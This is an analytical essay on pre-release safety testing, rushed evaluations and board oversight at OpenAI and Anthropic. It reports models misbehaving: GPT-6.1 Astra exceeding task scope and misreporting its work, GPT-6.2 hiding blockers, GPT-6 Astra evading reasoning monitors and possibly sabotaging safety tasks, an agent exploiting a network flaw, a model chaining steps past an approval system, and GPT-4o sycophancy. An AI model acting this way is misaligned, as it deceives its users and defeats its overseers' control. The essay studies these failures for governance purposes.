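The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the first big test of the company's new Preparedness Framework. That July, The Washington Post published an account based partly on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They said some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The testers did these tests in one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

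A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that testing was limited to a single week but said that was enough time to finish. This person called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

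The two sides therefore agree on how long the testing lasted but disagree about whether it was enough. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing in the article suggests that the model was dangerous. William Saunders, a former research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had resigned in February and was talking about a wider pattern.

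The preparedness team had planned for the short testing period by doing dry runs in the weeks before and lining up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, its representative agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

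The plan was a good idea because it let the company keep its launch date without committing to an untested model. But it depended on testers finding something alarming, which is less likely in a shorter test. An inconclusive result would presumably have let the newer version go ahead.

The team also warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results. The advisers' time matters as much as the testers', because the advisers have to notice when a test was weak or two results conflict. OpenAI's current framework, written a year later, sets no minimum reading time. Its fast track for urgent reports covers only cases where a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, so a late model with a launch date to meet wouldn't qualify.

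### From months to days

Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testing time had shrunk instead. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) said the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing. They said staff and outside groups got just days to assess new models, with fewer resources and less thorough tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* noted that GPT-4 had received six months. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

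The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, because OpenAI spent part of those six months making the model safer rather than testing it. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers with only a few days would have missed them unless they already knew where to look.

OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models given extra training on dangerous tasks, but the newspaper found that it had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that companies that skip such tests may underestimate the worst risks. Another former employee objected to OpenAI testing "near-final" versions, and called it bad practice to release a different model from the one evaluated.

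OpenAI replied that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it launched, and that automation had made its testing faster. If the automated tests are quick, the company can easily check that the versions match by repeating the tests on the final one, and it can show its leaders both sets of scores.

A week later, the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, and a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. That document describes what OpenAI intends to do, so it can't show how long anyone spent testing a particular model. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that even insiders had trouble telling what the company had promised and whether it had followed through.

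### Safety documents that came late or not at all

Public documents also came out late. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and published its system card on August 8. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, but didn't publish the model card, its equivalent of a system card, until April 16. Google explained that the release was experimental. That is a weak excuse if the public can already use the model, because the label doesn't change what people can do with it.

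OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card, and told the news site TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, which promises test results for "major deployments". The company decides which releases are major, though GPT-4.1 may not have been dangerous enough to need a system card. That week, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported accusations that OpenAI was favouring speed over safety and failing to deliver timely reports on its testing.

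When a system card is late, the internal recommendation may still have been on time. The chief executive may have had a complete report while someone else was still preparing the public version. But outsiders lose the chance to find a mistake before the release.

More recently, OpenAI has published at least one system card before the model's general release. Mowshowitz reviewed that card in *GPT-5.6* while still waiting for the release. The US government may be partly responsible for the gap. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch and approve access customer by customer.

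### The pace in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. The document describes three stages, isolated research, employee use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. Before public release, staff review the alerts that monitors raised during employee use.

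Testing a model before internal use should help with deadlines, because some of the evidence then exists well ahead of the last week before launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls the alignment tests at this stage "blocking", meaning that a model has to pass them before it can be used internally.

OpenAI has also accepted delays. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in training used a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. Testers can't run evaluations during a pause like that, so it gives them more time only if the launch date also moves.

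Even so, the releases remain close together. The government's request about GPT-5.6 came in late June, and OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, according to the programmer Simon Willison. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that by September 28 the company had already decided to delay a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's claim to be slowing down is believable, but it means that the company is moving more slowly than it otherwise would have.

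Outsiders can work out little about testing time from Astra's dates. OpenAI released the model 27 days after first finding that it might be Critical for cybersecurity, and two days after confirming that it was. OpenAI had been strengthening the safeguards since August, so it did not have to design them in those two days, which would have been far too little time. Outsiders cannot tell when the SAG received the final Safeguards Report or how long the group had to read it.

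As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published how many days its own testers or outside groups usually get. It has started letting some outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, work in a secure environment on its site. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first. They could examine the safeguards before a final model existed, which evaluators who receive a finished model a few days before launch cannot do. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that the companies still make the final decision on what to release and when.

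### Whether short tests can be enough

OpenAI's case for testing models in days is stronger than it may sound. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve some models without a major new training run, and that automated tests can keep up with this faster pace. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases would need few new ones and little new stress-testing. If a new model differs only slightly from the last, repeating six months of work would mostly confirm what the testers already know.

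The objection is that an automated test finds mainly what someone built it to find. In July 2026, OpenAI described a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes found a way through. OpenAI's tests had not caught these failures before employees began using the model. Someone designing a test for models that give up would have had little reason to continue it past the first time a restriction blocked the model.

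Reusing safeguards failed in the same case. The existing approval system judged actions one at a time, so the model could reach a forbidden outcome through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions, and turned the incidents into new tests. Those tests should catch the same failure next time, but the test collection grows partly by adding failures that have already happened.

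OpenAI concluded that no test can perfectly match real use, so companies need to start with limited, monitored access and be ready to withdraw it. This is a sound argument for releasing in stages but a weaker one for cutting tests short, because withdrawing a model can't undo harm already done, and limited access protects people only if monitoring detects the problem.

The length of testing should therefore depend on how new the model's behaviour is. A few days may be plenty for a cheaper copy of a familiar model, but if a model can work unsupervised for much longer than its predecessor, people need time to watch it and invent new tests. This is difficult to arrange if the company sets the launch date before it knows which kind of model it has.

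### Signs of a rushed recommendation

Some signs of a rush appear in the recommendation itself, and others only in the dates around it. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, which the recommendation's writers should be able to give.

| Sign | What would excuse it |
|---|---|
| Staff tested a different version from the one for release | They repeated the automated tests on the final version and list what changed |
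| A score is close to the threshold, but there is no deep dive | They already treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold |
| There is no account of how long elicitation took | The same methods recently worked on a very similar model |
| Outside testers are missing, or had only a few days | They tested a close predecessor, and their findings still apply |
| The advisers received the report just before the decision | They had seen most of the results as they came in |
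| Important tests will take place after the launch | Access will be limited until the results arrive |
| The only option on offer is release on schedule | None, since a delay or a limited release is nearly always possible |

A director who can ask only one question should ask for four dates in order: when training ended, when testing ended, when the advisers got the report, and when the company first told anyone outside the safety team that the launch was going ahead. OpenAI, for example, sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the first safety test.

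## Warnings that were set aside and warnings that stopped a release

Leaders can receive a timely warning and still release the model. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and had to withdraw it within days. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in two areas.

### GPT-4o and the testers who thought something was off

The April update to ChatGPT combined several changes that had each looked helpful on their own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

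Before the launch, OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour.

| Evidence | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Users may like being flattered |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

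OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because the users in the trial had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

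The testers' impression carried little weight partly because nobody had turned it into a claim that others could check. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but some testers were more concerned about the new tone and style. A leader who hears that a model feels off doesn't know how often it misbehaves or whether anyone could get hurt. OpenAI's process also favoured other evidence, since the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress.

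The results of the user trial were weaker evidence than they looked, though. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, and it used the same kind of rating to judge such trials. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial, so the good results partly reflected its sycophancy. The expert testers were better placed to notice this fault because they knew OpenAI's written principles for its models, which discourage sycophancy.

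OpenAI could have waited a few days to check the testers' impression, although it presents the choice as launching or withholding the update. Staff could have written a hundred messages in which users describe bad plans, then counted how often the old and new versions encouraged those plans. The company already had researchers studying emotional reliance on its models. A vague impression should justify a short test, but it shouldn't always stop a launch, since testers can simply dislike a change of style.

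OpenAI now promises to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It has committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but he compared this longer one to a good post-mortem of a technical outage (Willison, 2025). In it, OpenAI is unusually candid about the evidence but does not name the people who made the decision. OpenAI also never says that any tester asked it to stop the launch, so the explanation doesn't establish that those people overruled a recommendation.

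### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, the day before its developer conference, it confirmed that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press.

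Jain told The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the newspaper did not name the evaluations. Jain did identify the two problem areas: the model sometimes went beyond the authorised scope of a task without asking, and it did not always report accurately what it had done.

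Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6.1 was otherwise supposed to be a large step forward, especially at working without human help. That makes both faults more serious, because a person who leaves a model to work alone for hours depends on its report to find out whether it did anything it shouldn't have.

The two evaluations Jain left unnamed may be among five tests in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI listed three of these under obeying restrictions and two under avoiding deception, one of which involved a broken search tool. It does not appear to have published GPT-6.1's scores on any of the five, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was slightly or much worse.

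Outsiders also don't know who recommended the cancellation or whether anyone argued for releasing the model. Gangwar writes that OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and Jain defended the outcome in public, but neither fact establishes who made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have advised against release, or the matter may never have reached it, since its main job is to assess the risk of severe harm. The outcome is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode that deception could block a launch.

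OpenAI had a particular reason to worry about a less honest model, because it already knew that GPT-6 Astra could, when told to, evade the monitors that read its reasoning. Transformer reported that OpenAI considered the model's underlying alignment the "main lever" for avoiding harm, with monitoring as an additional layer. If that is right, worse alignment would weaken the company's most important protection.

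Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that GPT-6 Astra was sabotaging safety-related tasks it didn't like. There is no public information on whether Williams raised this before the release, or with whom.

### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. The new model may well be a repaired version of the cancelled one. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI intended to keep using the same base model while it worked on the safety failings.

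The repair seems to have been incomplete. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception".

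If a user asks for a summary of sales figures from three files and one is missing, a model that summarises the other two without mentioning the missing file gives a misleading report, even if every figure is correct. This is less serious than lying about what it did, but it falls in one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 was found to be deficient. Several standards could explain why OpenAI released one model and cancelled the other.

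| Possible standard | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Does it explain both decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment test may get worse | Fails | Fails | No |
| A model may not get worse at both keeping to its task and reporting on it | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Any decline must be small | Size not public | OpenAI judged the decline acceptable | Possibly |
| Any decline must have a workable remedy | Not known | Added instructions reduce the omissions | Possibly |

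Jackson calls it "a potentially dangerous combination" when a model both oversteps its task and leaves things out of its reports. A standard that considers the two faults together would be sensible, because a model that oversteps but reports it gives people a chance to repair the damage, and one that leaves things out but keeps to its task can do less damage.

The size of the decline could matter just as much. If, to use invented figures, GPT-6 Astra had failed to mention obstacles in 10% of test tasks, GPT-6.1 in 30% and GPT-6.2 in 12%, the two decisions would be easy to reconcile. If GPT-6.2 had instead failed in 28%, OpenAI would have to explain why almost the same result as GPT-6.1's was acceptable in November.

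Having a remedy also matters. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. But developers who build their own products on the model may not use those instructions, so the remedy may not protect their customers.

Another possible explanation is that cancelling two models in two months would have been expensive, so OpenAI's leaders accepted in November what they had rejected in September. I know of no evidence for this, but OpenAI could rule it out by publishing the three models' scores on the same tests.

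Even a consistent comparison with the previous model would have weaknesses. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's highlights from the system card, which say that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

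That is a reasonable worry, especially since the new model was also OpenAI's first release to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responds that it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Judging whether these make up for the weaker monitoring would require the Safeguards Report, which is not public.

The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, wasn't a very demanding benchmark either, because a new model could match it and still behave badly. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra in simulated software projects. Jackson reports that the model attacked these projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had, and created fake identities to deceive developers. It often appeared to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it described as real.

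Users' experience of GPT-6.2 since its release is another reason for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes mostly negative feedback and complains that the model often drifts from what the user wanted towards whatever an AI grader would reward. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged more mildly that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Anecdotes like these can't establish how often the model drifts, but they concern its ability to keep to a task, which had improved in OpenAI's simulated tests. The GPT-4o episode is a good reason to investigate such complaints.

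A warning did lead OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 before launch. Mowshowitz was writing about the finished product, but SecureBio had received early versions on October 26. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version that ran without its biological classifiers. Earlier models tested this way had refused to help people evade screening, but this one rarely refused. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. With the classifiers still off, the new version refused every request in the test.

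This warning was useful because it identified a specific fault in a specific version, it came more than two weeks before the launch, and OpenAI could check whether the fix had worked. The danger to the public was probably small, because every version with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout. The result does not show whether OpenAI corrected the general weakness or mainly the behaviour that SecureBio had tested.

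### Models that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because it was worried about how well the model could find flaws in important software and turn them into attacks. The partners were to use the model to find and fix those flaws. This gave defenders a head start that they would not have had if Anthropic had either released the model to everyone or shelved it.

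Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The decision reflects well on the people who made it, but it is weak evidence that the policy works, because different leaders could have followed the same rules and released the model to everyone.

Model 2, the unreleased model in Anthropic's August Risk Report, is harder to classify, because outsiders can only guess why Anthropic has no plans to release it. Keeping it internal would count as heeding a safety warning only if the company had judged it too dangerous to release.

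Holding a model back also does not by itself reduce the risks inside the company. Anthropic's staff use Model 2, so it could still tamper with the company's research or speed up the development of more dangerous models. According to Ray, Jain made a related point about GPT-6.1, telling reporters that OpenAI wanted to develop models safely whether or not it released them.

### What former staff say about safety advice

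Several people who left OpenAI have said that it gave safety too little weight. They described different problems, and most of their statements are about the company's priorities in general.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control future, much more capable AI, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The complaint about computing power is specific, but it concerns resources rather than a rejected recommendation. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

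Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. His most concrete example was a Microsoft test of GPT-4 in India that allegedly began without the required safety approval. When The New York Times reported his criticisms that June, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" systems.

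William Saunders, the former research engineer who had criticised rushed safety work, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. His testimony comes closest to a claim about release decisions, but he had left before the GPT-4o launch and long before the company adopted its current framework.

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial, and said a main reason for leaving was to work and publish more independently. People sometimes add him to this list, but none of this means that the leaders had ignored his advice.

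Two departures in February 2026 provide little evidence about releases. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he didn't name a particular decision. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it introduced advertising in ChatGPT.

None of these people publicly described a chief executive rejecting a written recommendation against a release. Such cases may be rare, or advisers may seldom put their strongest objections in writing. Former staff may also not have felt free to disclose such cases. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company then released former staff from these terms but still requires them to protect confidential information.

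The accounts are also a skewed sample, because people who leave unhappy have more reason to speak than people who stay and think their advice counts. Still, Leike and Saunders had worked on safety inside the company, and they independently described the same conflict between safety work and product launches. Their statements are good evidence that the conflict existed in 2024, but they don't show how OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 two years later.

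### Whether the company should be the one to decide

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 and deserves credit for it, but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A company has strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic after the cancellation. Even if OpenAI continues to behave well, a competitor further behind may release a model with similar faults. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough.

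A reader replied that only the company that made a model can decide not to release it. But nobody is proposing to force OpenAI to release GPT-6.1. A government could gain the right to stop a release while the company kept its right to refuse one. If OpenAI had judged GPT-6.1 acceptable, the government's right is the one that would have mattered.

A better objection is that governments depend on the companies for much of the evidence. OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 before its release, but they might look less hard if a bad score could trigger a ban, which is also a risk with an internal veto. This is a reason to give the regulator its own testers and access to the internal results. The objection doesn't much weaken Jackson's point about competitors, because a careful company can't stop a careless competitor.

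Outsiders can't tell from publicised cancellations how often leaders follow safety advice, because they don't know how many warnings there were. Suppose advisers object to two releases at one company and twenty at another, and each company's leaders cancel one. The first company has followed half of the warnings and the second 5%, but the public sees one cancelled release at each.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is better evidence than some other refusals because it was costly, coming just before a major conference and a planned launch. There were signs that investors were reacting badly to safety concerns, which makes a publicity stunt less likely, though Jackson accepts that talk of danger has helped make AI companies' products seem powerful. The decision shows that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, at least when the faults are clear and a replacement is only weeks away.

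Without publishing any sensitive advice, companies could give outsiders a much better idea of how often leaders set aside warnings. OpenAI could report each year how many times its Safety Advisory Group recommended release, release with conditions, or more testing, and how many times leaders did something else. Anthropic could do the same for objections from its internal reviewers. These counts would miss cases where advisers softened their requests in advance, and they wouldn't distinguish minor conditions from major ones, but they would include the warnings that leaders set aside.

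## What boards are told, and when

A board can overrule a chief executive who sets a warning aside, but only if it hears about the warning. Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about a model from the executives who want to release it. Those executives therefore write the last internal summary of the evidence, which the board uses to check their decision.

### What OpenAI promises its directors

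OpenAI issued its draft framework on December 18, 2023, a month after its board had fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him. In it, OpenAI promised that directors would receive appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask". The preparedness team would also send a monthly report to the SAG, the company's leaders and the board. When the SAG's chair forwarded a case to the leaders, with possible next steps and the reasons for them, the chair would share it with the board too.

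In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the draft with version 2, whose appendix on decision-making no longer promises the monthly report, the shared cases or the unrequested documents. It says the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will be "given visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from the leaders. The 2023 draft already had that wording, alongside the automatic reports. OpenAI's change log describes the revision as clarifying the governance process and doesn't mention the reports.

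OpenAI may well send the board's Safety and Security Committee more than version 2 of its Preparedness Framework requires. But a director could have full visibility into the process, knowing who sits on the Safety Advisory Group and when it meets, without learning what the group advised about a particular model.

There are decent reasons to send directors less information: they may stop reading a report that arrives every month, and a small committee can examine a few cases more closely than a whole board could. But a right to ask for information is most useful to someone who already suspects a problem. If a company releases twelve models in a year and its leaders overrule the safety advisers on one, a committee that asks for the papers on three models chosen at random has a one in four chance of seeing the disagreement.

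Model X's advisers wanted a decision by Friday and access for vetted customers only. Under the 2023 draft, directors would have received this advice too, and could have called the two dissenting advisers before Friday. Under version 2, they might hear the following week that the chief executive had approved a general release after the SAG's review. That would be true, but it would omit that the SAG had recommended limiting access to vetted customers.

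### What reaches Anthropic's board and Trust

Anthropic promises its directors more material than OpenAI promises its own. But the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually get the main part, the Risk Report, only after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic promises to share the report "promptly" but doesn't specify a number of days.

| What Anthropic sends | Who receives it | When |
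|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, decisions and internal criticism | Board and Trust | Promptly after the two executives approve the report |
| Risk Report, if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision | Board and Trust | Before final approval, because both must agree |
| Briefings on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses | Trust | Regularly, with no stated interval |
| Reports of possible breaches of the policy, proven or not | Board | Every quarter |
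| A proven breach that involves a material safety risk | Board | Promptly |
| The company's goals for reducing risk | Board and Trust | No stated date |

The internal criticism is the most valuable item here because it shows directors what the company's own staff doubted, even if the executives were satisfied. But a director who finds one of those doubts convincing may have to ask the company to withdraw a model that customers are already using.

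Anthropic's board may not see a model covered in a Risk Report until about seven months after the model's release. Each report needs to cover only the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date can be left to the next report, which may come six months later. Anthropic also doesn't promise to give directors its separate analysis of a much more capable model before the public sees it.

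The Trust may hear about a new model sooner, because its briefings cover plans as well as past events. Anthropic made these briefings a formal requirement in April 2026. But the Trust normally has no vote on a release, so if it learned something alarming in a briefing, it would have to persuade the executives or the board to act.

The outside review that the Trust can request won't usually arrive in time to help with the original decision either. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments could arrive more than five weeks after directors first read the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish these reviews before directors see the report.

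The quarterly updates on possible breaches also include reports that the company has investigated and dismissed, so executives can't keep a complaint from the board by deciding that it has no merit. But they decide whether a breach is serious enough to report to the board immediately, so directors might learn of one up to three months late, which is still sooner than OpenAI's board has learned of some problems in the past.

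### What OpenAI's board missed in 2022 and 2023

In those years, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and could fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Several people who worked with him at the time have described how he kept directors informed. Some gave interviews, and some testified in 2026 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against the company. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they had reason to pick the most damaging material. But the witnesses were under oath, and former directors had made some of the same claims well before the trial.

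The best-known example is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024). She repeated the claim in a sworn deposition, saying "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," according to the Daily Journal.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and its executives may not have thought it important enough to mention to the board. If so, they were badly wrong, which is a risk whenever executives choose what the board needs to know. Still, the episode is only weak evidence about safety, because the board might not have objected to the launch even if it had been told beforehand.

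An episode in India was more serious because Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 there without the required approval of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). The DSB was then a joint OpenAI and Microsoft board that reviewed releases of OpenAI's models. According to Windows Central's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, an independent director heard about this only from an employee, after a board meeting that Altman had attended. This appears to be the same test that Daniel Kokotajlo criticised after leaving OpenAI.

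The New Yorker later identified the director as Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. An employee took her aside as she left the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the breach as one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman.

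Published accounts variously call the model GPT-4 or an early ChatGPT, but they agree that Microsoft skipped the review and that the board didn't hear about it from Altman. McCauley found out because one employee happened to speak up. Under Anthropic's current rules, its board would probably have learned of a similar breach within three months, if someone had reported it. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promises to investigate reported breaches but doesn't promise to tell the board about them.

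Directors also received wrong information about what the DSB had approved. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. In her 2024 interview, which PYMNTS also covered, Toner claimed more broadly that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes on multiple occasions.

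Altman might have been mistaken about the three enhancements, or repeated what someone else had told him, but either way the directors would have been wrong about which features had passed a safety review. They could have avoided this if the DSB had sent them its decisions directly.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism's *Under Oath* reports. The Verge (2026) adds that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

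Hagey had reported much the same dispute a year earlier. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz lists Hagey's findings, including that the company's top lawyer denied saying GPT-4 Turbo could skip the review. Mowshowitz thinks there was a reasonable case for skipping it, but objects to the alleged misstatement of the lawyer's view. It therefore remains unclear whether the model needed a review, but Murati's testimony is good evidence that the lawyers had not settled the question as she says Altman described.

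In both cases, someone could check the claim because it was about a decision other people had made. A director would find it much harder to check a claim such as "the remaining risk is low", because there is no second person to ask and no record of a vote.

Even an accurate account of approvals by OpenAI's safety board, the DSB, would have been of limited use to directors. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, Toner described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If Toner was right, approval in 2022 showed that a model had been through a process, but was little evidence that it was safe.

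By the time they fired Altman, the directors no longer trusted what he told them. McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra. Hagey reported that Altman had told Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had not said.

### How Altman and OpenAI responded

Altman denies being dishonest. DW reported that when Musk's lawyer asked him in court whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so." The lawyer also named four people who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, namely Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". These answers are too general to establish what he told the board about a particular approval.

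Responding for OpenAI to Toner's 2024 interview, board chair Bret Taylor said an independent review had found that the old board's decision to fire Altman was "not based on concerns regarding product safety". This is partly consistent with Toner's own account, since she had said in December 2023 that the firing was about trust and not AI safety (Robison, 2023). At the trial, former directors attributed the firing to a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

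A board can lose confidence in a chief executive's reports without concluding that any product is dangerous. If the reports are unreliable, the board may be unable to tell whether a product is dangerous. The review's finding therefore doesn't show that directors had received accurate safety information.

The new directors received the review in a very condensed form. The law firm WilmerHale conducted it but wrote no report, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary of The New Yorker's investigation. The firm instead briefed two directors, Taylor and Larry Summers, in person. Altman told the magazine he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received the briefings. In another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie".

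Whoever is right about the briefings, an oral report is a poor basis for oversight because directors who join later can't read it and those who heard it have no text to check their memories against. Some board members told The New Yorker that doubts about the review could make another investigation necessary.

### The committee that can stop a release

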